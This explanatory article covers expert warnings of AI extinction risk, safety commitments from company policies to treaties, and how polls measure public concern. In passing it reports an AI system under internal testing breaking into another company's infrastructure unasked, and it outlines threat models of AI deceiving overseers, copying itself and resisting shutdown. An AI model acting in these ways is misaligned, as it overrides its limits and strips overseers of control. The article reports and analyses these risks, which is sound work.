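# Public concern about AI, expert warnings of extinction, and whether people wait for agreed safety commitments before using it

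## What have AI experts warned of, and what do they want agreed first?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. AI researchers debated it among themselves for years. Starting in 2023, many of them and the heads of companies that build AI warned of it publicly. Some asked that development wait until experts agree it is safe.

Experts worry mainly about systems that do not exist yet. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Several leading companies say they intend to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers have not solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, and many doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence without solving it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks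 containment* describes how they think disaster could happen. People could use powerful AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. An AI system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Or AI could improve AI faster than humans can follow, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and become too capable for its makers to contain.

### Open letters from 2023 to 2025

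The public statements begin with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, though Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the day that Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and the founder of the Mila institute in Quebec, signed it.

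The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols. Outside experts would audit the work, and any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the labs would not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No general pause followed. The institute counts 31,810 signatures, though some early ones were doubtful. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that several supposed signatories denied any involvement.

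Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that made no demands. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. This time the organisers checked each name by email or personal contact. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that they kept the text short because people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The short text did not commit its signatories to any action.

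The Future of Life Institute made a new and much stronger demand on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories of its *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public also gives its "strong" backing, or "buy-in". They do not specify which scientists count, how broad the consensus must be, or how to measure buy-in.

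Signatories read the sentence differently. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His remark appears in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch release, which its website now dates to March 2026. The release defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the statement's own site has "essentially all". A prohibition would therefore apply sooner under the release's definition.

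### Warnings from inside the companies in 2026

In July 2026 an AI system that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, though nobody had asked it to. On 28 July employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among those who signed. The blogger thezvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories argue that the companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Yet they say competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a problem in game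 theory in which two players would both gain by holding back, but fail to do so because neither can rely on the other.

The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, went further. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that Fortune (2026) said had more than 150 million views. His central claim was that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Colleagues still at Anthropic then backed him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger,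 who leads the company's alignment science team, confirmed the belief and put his own estimate of the risk at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more worried.

Most of these arguments had been made before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier exits or mass statements since 2023 by people more senior than Coxon, including Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later with a similar complaint, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg also points out that a huge audience is not evidence that a claim is better founded than it was when few people read it.

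On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reports that he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that states cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

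A month later, on 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries published a narrower and more technical appeal, reported in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. They also argue that developers should at first keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks, and that independent overseers should supervise them.

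### Signatures and consensus

Expert consensus means broad agreement among the relevant researchers on a stated claim. A long list of signatures is weaker evidence, because signing shows only that a person could accept the text. thezvi, who supports "Pacing the Frontier", thinks its wording is deliberately ambiguous so that people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagree with one another. Andrew Trask, whose tally thezvi quotes, compared the names with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that only 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed, though senior people signed at a higher rate.

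Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, called the letter soft-pedalling. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90 percent, and that a bridge would be closed at once if engineers disagreed about it in that way. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the premise. He did not sign the October letter, and CNA reports his view that the year's incidents were mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about any existential risk.

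The probabilities that experts quote are also hard to compare. Researchers call such a figure a "p(doom)", but "doom" has no fixed meaning. Hubinger was speaking of the death of all humans within ten years. Amodei's 25 percent is the chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios presents Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as the chance of extinction, while Lichtenberg presents it as the chance of a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, talks mostly about loss of control. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of this happening irreversibly "in the very near term", and Christiano wrote elsewhere that most people could die if it did. That would still fall short of extinction, and people might also survive a permanent loss of control. Surveys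 sometimes count permanent loss of control as extinction risk, which makes their numbers higher than a strict definition would.

Experts come closest to agreement on procedure. *Coordinated Pausing*, a policy paper on how frontier developers could halt work together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent agreed that labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and about 93 percent agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" ones. A researcher can favour both measures even while thinking extinction very unlikely. But the survey is too small to represent the field, and "sufficiently" leaves open how dangerous a capability must be before labs should pause.

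### From a company's promise to a treaty

A safety commitment is a promise by a company or a state to test, limit or delay AI. It is voluntary if nobody can enforce it, and binding if law or a treaty can. The forms it might take run from weak to strong:

| Form | Who can enforce it | What existed by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | The company itself | Pauses in training that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to make |
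| A joint voluntary pledge | Nobody | The Seoul commitments of 2024; the White House accord of September 2026 |
| A law | Regulators and courts | The European Union's AI Act; frontier safety laws in some US states |
| A binding treaty | The states that join it | None that limits frontier AI |

The problem with a company's own policy is that the company also decides when it has done enough. After the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. OpenAI then told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, as Nolan reported in September.

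At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly promised to publish safety frameworks, to name the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those levels. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The 400 scientists of October regard such voluntary commitments as insufficient.

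Officials and legislators disagree about whether existing laws are enough to address the danger. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The American legislators behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier safety sound far less confident. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on 4 September, they urged the labs to voluntarily coordinate the pace of development, which they said was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a federal ban on superintelligence, but Congress had not acted on it.

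A treaty would address the complaint that nobody can slow down alone. Lichtenberg reports that a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence after Coxon's post. The ban that the Future of Life Institute's signatories want would presumably need a similar agreement, since a ban in one country leaves the others free to continue. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" believe the tools to check and enforce such a deal do not exist yet, so they asked for those first.

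The October 2025 signatories want a legally binding ban that could end only with both scientific agreement and public consent. Legal force and expert agreement don't always occur together, since a parliament can pass a strict law that half the field opposes, and experts can agree on a test that no company has to run.

### Comparing public opinion with expert opinion

Public opinion can track expert opinion in three senses. It tracks in level if lay people judge the risk to be about as large as researchers do, in ranking if both groups put the same risks first, and in timing if public concern moves after experts issue warnings. A population could pass one of these tests and fail another. People might name the same chance of extinction as the average researcher but worry more about their electricity bills, so the issue would have low salience, meaning a low place among their priorities. Or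 they might have held that view since long before any expert spoke, in which case the warnings did not cause the match in level. Experts' own views range from LeCun's to Soares's, so there is no single expert figure for the public to match.

Nearly all the evidence about public opinion comes from polls, which need to be read with some care. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, for instance from a list of addresses, so that almost every adult has a known chance of selection. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually through a website, and the pollster then weights the answers so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. This matters for polls about AI because people who sign up for online surveys may well be more at ease with technology than the general population. An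 online poll can be of either kind, since some randomly recruited panels also answer on the web.

A poll's margin of error covers only random sampling error. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults from September 2026, with a margin of 3 percentage points. The poll found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, so the true share was probably between 36 and 42 percent. The August figure was 36 percent. Because both polls have sampling error, the margin on the change between them is about 4 points if the August sample was of similar size. The 3-point rise may be real, but these two polls can't establish it.

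Wording can change a result by more than that. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that the institute ran just before launching its statement. Its headline figure of 64 percent combines people who want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe with people who never want it. The launch release by Hardin attaches the 64 percent to the milder position alone. It also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. His figure counts everyone as an opponent, whatever they answered, except the 5 percent who favoured developing it as quickly as possible.

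Wording also affects experts' answers. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI as the cause, the typical answer rose to 10 percent, even though that is only one of the ways AI could lead to such an outcome.

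## How many people think AI could end humanity?

Wording matters at least as much when pollsters ask the public these questions. Five polls taken between October 2025 and October 2026 asked Americans whether AI endangers humanity's existence, and their headline figures range from 27 to 73 percent.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which nearly three in four adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, so polling began about two weeks after Coxon's resignation. The lowest comes from The Argument, an American online magazine that runs its own polls. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't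 care*, reported that 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

The other three polls fall in between. Politico reported from its September poll that 63 percent of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. A year earlier, 53 percent of the 1,770 adults surveyed by Yahoo/YouGov (2025) thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). When ABC News, the Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos asked about extinction by name, 33 percent saw a high risk, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

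| Poll | What the figure counts | Share | Sample | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% | 1,202 US adults | 24–27 September 2026 |
| Politico, in Common Dreams | At least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% | 2,064 US adults, online | 13–15 September 2026 |
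| Yahoo/YouGov | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | 1,770 US adults, online | 23–27 October 2025 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | A "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% | US adults on Ipsos's randomly recruited panel | Published October 2026 |
| The Argument, in Jain | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | 3,008 US registered voters | 29 May–3 June 2026 |

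Sampling error can't explain a gap of 46 points, since polls of this size have margins of roughly 2 to 4 points. The samples differ somewhat. YouGov relies on volunteers, Ipsos recruits its panel at random, and The Argument left out adults who are not registered to vote. Two of the polls came before the warnings of September 2026, which may have raised concern, and three came after. But the polls that found 73 percent and 33 percent were both taken after the warnings and within weeks of each other, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the questions.

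### Concern, likelihood and time

Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were, not what they expected to happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could reasonably be very concerned about it, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

In an early 2023 YouGov poll, 46 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) noted that respondents could have taken "concerned" to mean that extinction was probable, that it would be terrible, that they felt anxious about it, or some mixture of these. In April 2023 it therefore asked 2,444 US adults about worry and likelihood separately. It estimated that 72 percent worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and that fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. The question covered every kind of negative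 effect, so daily worry about extinction was presumably rarer.

People's answers about how likely AI is to cause extinction depended heavily on the time frame in the question. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 percent of adults thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. YouGov's poll that month set no time frame, and 44 percent called it at least somewhat likely. The answer scales also contributed to the gap. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", which suits a person who thinks extinction improbable but can't rule it out. On a scale without that option, the same person might choose "somewhat likely".

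None of the five recent headline figures is tied to a time frame, so they include people, possibly many, who are thinking of the distant future. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 51 percent of respondents thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, from any cause, but only 18 percent thought so about the next ten years. An expert such as Hubinger, who gives a probability for the coming decade, is answering a much narrower question.

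### "Could", "will" and how much risk counts

Quinnipiac's question is also the mildest of the five. It includes both "could" and "potentially", and something can threaten human survival without ending it. The Politico and Yahoo/YouGov results use the phrase "destroy humanity", which is stronger but still vague. Some respondents may have had the collapse of civilisation in mind, and Common Dreams paraphrased Politico's result as a risk that AI "could wipe out human society". The two lowest results, from ABC and The Argument, are the only ones that explicitly mention extinction.

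YouGov's polls suggest how much difference more severe wording can make. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 adult citizens how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race, and 43 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's combined share for the same two answers was 30 points higher. The polls were fifteen months apart, so some of the rise may be real. Another YouGov survey, published by March 2026, asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming AI. It found 41 percent concerned, which suggests that opinion had not shifted much before that spring.

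The Politico figure of 63 percent combines three answers on a scale of risk offered by Public First, the London firm that ran the poll. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the figure drops to 37 percent. The poll didn't define a moderate risk in numbers, so one person might choose the word for a 5 percent chance and another for a 40 percent chance.

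"Could destroy humanity one day" is therefore a poor summary of that poll. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that a further 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. Taken literally, the phrase also covers people who see a very small risk, so 63 percent is too low. Many readers will take it to mean that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, and 63 percent is far too high an estimate of how many expect that.

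The polls' results are much closer if one counts only the stronger answers. In Politico's poll 37 percent saw a significant risk or near-certainty, in Quinnipiac's 38 percent were very concerned, and in ABC's 33 percent saw a high risk. The questions still differed, so the similarity may be partly luck. But all three polls date from September and October 2026, and the best estimate is probably that between a third and two-fifths of American adults regarded the danger as serious at that time.

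The choice of threshold also changes how the parties compare. Politico found that 17 percent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and the same share of Kamala Harris's thought destruction almost certain, but 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. ABC's question produced a wider gap, with 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans answering "high risk". An older Reuters/Ipsos poll found more concern among Trump voters. Business Insider reported that 70 percent of his 2020 voters said AI poses an existential threat, compared with 60 percent of Joe Biden's. Republicans may have changed their minds since then, but the polls also asked different questions, so these figures are not good evidence of a reversal.

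In that Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of respondents overall agreed, nearly three times the share who disagreed. Survey researchers distrust the poll's agree-or-disagree format because some people agree with almost any statement.

### What else the questionnaire mentions

All five pollsters named the danger before asking about it. Fewer people would almost certainly mention AI if asked an open question, such as "What might bring about the end of humanity?", because they would have to think of it themselves.

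YouGov came across a related effect in April 2023. Its first poll that month, of 20,810 adults, had produced the figure of 46 percent concerned about AI ending the human race, and readers complained that the earlier questions had steered people towards it. One of these was about AI overtaking human intelligence. Another mentioned the open letter of March 2023 and its "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens with a different design:

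- It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about the letter to after the extinction questions.
- It began with the end of humanity in general, before naming any cause.
- It listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction.
- It let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and 10 percent did.

The result was 46 percent again, which is some evidence that the original figure did not depend on leading questions. It isn't proof, because YouGov made all the changes at once instead of randomly assigning people different versions. Removing the alarming preamble might have lowered concern while the opening questions about the end of humanity raised it by the same amount.

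In the second poll, people expressed more concern about human extinction when YouGov named certain causes. Before it mentioned any cause, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Yet 66 percent were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, and the same share about a world war. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity must also fear that humanity will end. YouGov attributed the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more probable than the general event that includes it. Concern about AI was only 3 points higher than concern when no cause was named, a difference about the size of the margin of error.

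Some people will say yes to nearly anything on such a list. A quarter of respondents thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Presumably some of the people who say AI will probably end humanity answer this way.

The Yahoo/YouGov poll shows signs of the same thing. The question about AI destroying humanity comes after at least 19 others on AI, many of them about chatbots and several rather gloomy, such as whether people felt addicted to chatbots or thought chatbots made them dumber. Respondents also rated some statements that are hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) reports that 61 percent thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", while SmarterArticles reports that 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. If the whole sample rated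 both statements, at least 24 percent must have called both likely.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. A computer virus can get out of control without being smarter than its author, and people could do enormous harm with an AI that is no smarter than they are. Many Americans seem to have human misuse in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Still, a quarter of the sample is a lot of people to hold such a specific combination of views, and it seems more likely that many judged each statement separately and said "somewhat likely" to whatever sounded plausible.

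This may partly explain why Yahoo/YouGov got 53 percent and The Argument only 27, although both asked about likelihood. That gap is the hardest to explain. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", and registered voters are older on average than the adult population, and older Americans are less likely to expect extinction. Neither poll assigned different wordings at random, so there is no way to tell how many points each difference accounts for.

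ABC's respondents had more to compare extinction with, because they rated several possible consequences of AI. The share who saw a high risk was 73 percent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent for it eliminating many jobs, 62 percent for people losing the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 percent for it increasing economic inequality. Extinction had the lowest share. After the Hugging Face break-in that summer, respondents who had just called hacking a high risk might have hesitated to give extinction the same rating.

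The number can be much lower when people compare AI with other threats. Rethink Priorities also asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and estimated that 42 percent of adults would choose nuclear war and 4 percent AI. Climate change came second, and AI ranked below pandemics and asteroid impacts. The 4 percent is compatible with the 22 percent who thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, because some of them could still consider nuclear war more likely. In YouGov's poll of the same month, where people could express concern about as many causes as they liked, AI came fifth of nine. Both results date from the weeks after GPT-4 appeared, and AI might well rank higher now.

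Embarrassment could also distort answers, if people fear sounding hysterical or naive. Rethink Priorities tested this by asking respondents to guess how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, on the theory that people describe others more frankly than themselves. The median guess was 13 percent, not far above the 9 percent who said they thought so themselves. Rethink Priorities noted that people may overestimate how many others hold this belief, but the results don't suggest that many people are hiding their concern.

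### A poll from Russia

In early November 2026, the pollster Russian Field and the popular-science outlet Naked Science surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online. They asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that 18 percent thought the fears were definitely justified, 41 percent thought they were more or less justified, and 31 percent thought they were exaggerated. The first two figures add up to 59 percent, although the newspaper gives the total as "over 60%."

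The closest American equivalent is the 63 percent in the Yahoo/YouGov poll who thought it likely that AI would become too advanced to control. The numbers are similar, but a person can call a fear justified without thinking the outcome is likely. Neither figure measures extinction risk in the strict sense.

Concern rises with age in Russia but is higher among the young in the United States. Among Russians aged 18 to 29, 49 percent thought the fears justified, and the share rose with each age group to 68 percent of those over 60. In YouGov's American poll of 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. The polls asked different questions, so the contrast may come from the questions or from the countries. For instance, older people in both countries might worry about machines escaping control but doubt that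 this would kill everyone. The American finding that the young are more afraid may not hold elsewhere.

### How high AI ranks among people's priorities

Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 27 percent thought extinction likely, and 25 percent thought it likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2 percent who both thought extinction likely and named AI.

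Those 2 percent are about 7 percent of the people who think extinction likely. The other 4 percent who ranked AI among their top two issues are between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so the true shares could be a point or two higher or lower. But expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading issue. Most of those who did must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres.

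Jain's headline claim that the 25 percent "don't care" goes too far. Voters could list only two issues, so one who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Other ways of asking make AI look far more important. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important. The Argument's question made voters choose between issues, which makes it the better measure of salience.

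The Argument surveyed people before the Hugging Face break-in in July and the warnings in September, so the 6 percent figure may be out of date. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 69 percent said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, The Straits Times reported. But people can follow the news about AI without ranking it above the economy, and neither this poll nor AP-NORC's asked them to rank AI against other national issues.

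SmarterArticles offers two further signs that salience is low. In March 2026, Gallup surveyed Americans about 16 domestic worries. Healthcare ranked highest, and AI was not on the list. This is weak evidence, because respondents can't rate a topic that the pollster leaves out. In Britain, about 300 people marched past the London offices of several AI companies on 28 February 2026. PauseAI, one of the two groups behind the march, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Turnout depends on organisers and publicity as well as public feeling, but 300 is very few for a city of nine million.

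Rethink Priorities' 2023 data also show that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to worry about it day to day. This expectation was more strongly associated with worry than a belief in extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of the species. Jain similarly argues that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

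## How do people who are not specialists form a view of AI risk?

Hardly anyone who answers a poll about extinction can check the technical arguments, and the researchers who can check them disagree, so people must form their opinions some other way. Since the 1970s, psychologists and sociologists have studied how they do this, mostly by asking about hazards that lay people can't easily assess, such as nuclear power and chemicals. Their theories stress different substitutes for expertise: feelings about the hazard itself, trust in whoever manages it, news and conversation, or the positions of political leaders. The theories all predate chatbots, but recent American surveys allow some rough tests of them.

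### How much people know about AI

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an opt-in survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fifty-nine percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 percent in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48 percent. Random guessing between two answers would average 50 percent. The score is poor, though somewhat less so if respondents could also say they didn't know.

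People who use AI every day were far more confident but hardly better informed. Among them, 82 percent said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49 percent. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, concluded that using AI seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. The survey compared different people at one time, so it is also possible that confident people are quicker to take up AI.

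People's views of extinction risk probably depend more on what they believe AI can do than on whether they know how it works. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 41.5 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do." Anyone who believes this will find it hard to take warnings about loss of control seriously, though they could still fear what people might do with AI. Only 20.2 percent thought the systems could tell right from wrong. Believing they can't could make AI seem either dangerous or too stupid to be dangerous.

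### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and several colleagues began asking lay people how risky they thought various technologies and activities were. They also asked them to rate each hazard on other qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is and how many people it could kill at once. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) sums up the results of this method, known as the psychometric approach. Most of the qualities fall into two clusters, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards rate high on dread if they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and high on unfamiliarity if they seem new, invisible or poorly understood. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted it regulated.

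If the theory carries over to AI, people should see the most catastrophic and least familiar outcomes as the greatest risks, and their concern should fall as they get used to the technology. Superintelligence ought to score near the top on both catastrophic potential and unfamiliarity.

The first prediction fits the survey results poorly. In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 US adults from an opt-in panel how worried they were about eight possible outcomes of AI. The list included conscious robots but not extinction. People worried most about fake photos and audio influencing an election, with almost 40 percent "extremely concerned". Next came AI-generated calls and messages that trick people into giving up personal information. Both are new versions of familiar dangers. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans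 fear most* describes a similar result from Chapman University's survey of American fears in spring 2026, in which AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh. These harms would affect all of society, as the dread theory would suggest, but they are familiar kinds of harm. Neither survey asked people to rate AI for dread or unfamiliarity, so neither tests the theory directly.

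To test the second prediction, Palm and colleagues compared people who had used tools such as ChatGPT with people who had not. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each characteristic matters when the others are held constant. Concern and support for AI development both run from 1 to 7:

| Characteristic | Difference in concern | Difference in support for development |
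|---|---|---|
| Has used a tool such as ChatGPT | −0.26 | +0.86 |
| One point more optimistic about science | −0.17 | +0.22 |
| One point more agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| One point more agreement that Silicon Valley should be free to innovate | −0.17 | +0.38 |
| Is a woman | +0.27 | −0.36 |

Users were only about a quarter of a point less concerned than non-users, but the difference in their support for development was more than three times as large. Palm and colleagues asked how often people used AI tools, but the results appear to compare users with non-users. The answer options jumped from "never" to "once a week", so occasional users had no accurate choice.

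Other surveys also found little link between people's experience with AI and their worry about it. Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked 1,099 US adults about AI in mid-2023. People who encountered or read about AI more often tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.49) but saw only slightly less risk in it (−0.11). Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

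Even the small differences may not come from experience, because people who already like technology are more likely to try AI. David Brancaccio, who presented the Chapman results for Marketplace, said he couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity bred trust or heavy users were optimists to begin with. If familiarity did much to calm people, the rapid spread of AI should have had a visible effect. But between late 2024 and August 2026, according to Rutgers, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent while the share who were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent, though much else changed over that period.

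In Palm and colleagues' data, attitudes to science and caution mattered more than experience did. A person who fully agreed that scientists should understand every problem first would be about 1.3 points more concerned than someone who fully disagreed. This is partly circular, because wanting scientists to understand AI's problems is close to being worried about them. More surprisingly, the same difference in caution lowered support for developing AI by only 0.4 points. Many people evidently want scientists to understand the problems in advance and also want AI development to continue.

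### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

A person who can't estimate a risk might ask the easier question of whether they trust the people in charge of it. In *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) call this social trust, meaning a willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about a technology or another matter of public safety. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) proposed that trust matters only when people lack knowledge of a hazard.

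Their results fitted this idea, since trust went with lower perceived risk for hazards that people knew little about, but not for familiar ones. However, the participants were 91 students at one American university. In a later review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) acknowledges that researchers have often questioned how important trust is, and argues that the form of trust people rely on also matters. For instance, trusting a company to be honest is different from trusting it to be competent.

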